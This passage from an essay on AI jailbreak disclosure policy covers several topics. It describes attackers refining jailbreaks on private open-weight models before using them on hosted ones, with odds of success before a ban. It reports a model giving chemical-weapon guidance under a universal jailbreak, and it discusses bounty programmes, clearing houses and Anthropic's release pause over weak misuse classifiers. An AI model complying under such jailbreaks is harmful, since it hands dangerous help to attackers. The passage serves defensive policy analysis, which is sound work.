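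How dangerous this is depends on what open models can do. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 hacking challenges. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, safeguards on a hosted model can keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for about eight months, until they can get it from an open model with no effective safeguards. Defenders can use those months to fix the software that attackers would target with it.

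Open models may also help attackers break closed ones. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on models with a wide range of designs. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on a private copy of an open model, where nobody sees the failures, and then try it on a hosted one. If the jailbreak has a 30% chance of working on each attempt there, and one failure in ten leads to a ban, the formula above gives an 81% chance that it works before the attacker is banned.

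Jailbreaks don't always transfer from one model to another. In FAR.AI's tests, none of the random combinations that were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When a jailbreak does transfer, fixing it is more complicated than fixing a flaw in a library that many programs share. The library's maintainers can write one patch for everyone, but companies with different models have no common code to patch, so each has to learn about the jailbreak and then train and test its own repair. *Policy Pulse* describes universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than a bug in one company's product.

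### Where to report a jailbreak

Computer security has an established procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds one tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes the details. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can inform them all. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this since 1988.

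In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute considered how far the procedure for software vulnerabilities could work for AI. Professional Security reports that they suggested principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. They drew on the Institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents and on its own tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they also saw new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as a useful way to keep safeguards effective after release.

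A survey of 264 AI vendors found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Vendors that have one may still exclude jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left them out of their disclosure programmes, if they had such programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

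Google argues that problems of this kind need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. But not every jailbreak exposes a weakness that takes years to repair. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in under three weeks. Even when a company can't repair a weakness quickly, it may still want to know that people are exploiting it.

For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their existing programmes to sign confidentiality agreements that cover their findings indefinitely, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that it is then unclear whether researchers may tell another company that the same jailbreak works on its model, or warn a government. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging a report, because a record of known dangers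 could help someone prove negligence.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the government's action against the model.

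There is a good argument for keeping some details of AI flaws secret for longer than in software. Once a vendor has patched a program and users have installed the patch, publishing the exploit does limited damage. But a published jailbreak may still work on another company's model or, with small changes, on the repaired one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. In the longer run, they want an independent clearing house to grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a first version of the technical part of such a clearing house. The tool, FLARE-AI, passes reports about AI systems to the CERT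 Coordination Center.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

If repairs after release are uncertain, a developer can delay a model's release until its safeguards improve. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that it had recently done this. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

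The decision to wait goes against the usual economics of software, in which vendors often do better to release early and repair later. Delivering repairs to a hosted model can cost even less than delivering them to installed software. Waiting makes sense only if the company doubts that it can repair the safeguards in time, or expects serious harm before it does.

More capable models make that harm larger. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000, and a new model's answers are ten times as damaging as the old one's. To keep the expected damage the same, the classifier must miss only one in 10,000, even if attackers try no harder. A classifier that works as well as before can therefore become inadequate, so Anthropic's statement could be true even if its safeguards are stronger than ever.

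Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A company that pauses keeps only its own models from attackers, who can use an equally capable model instead if a competitor releases one with weaker filters. Amodei hopes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example, but he also proposes legislation, and Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.
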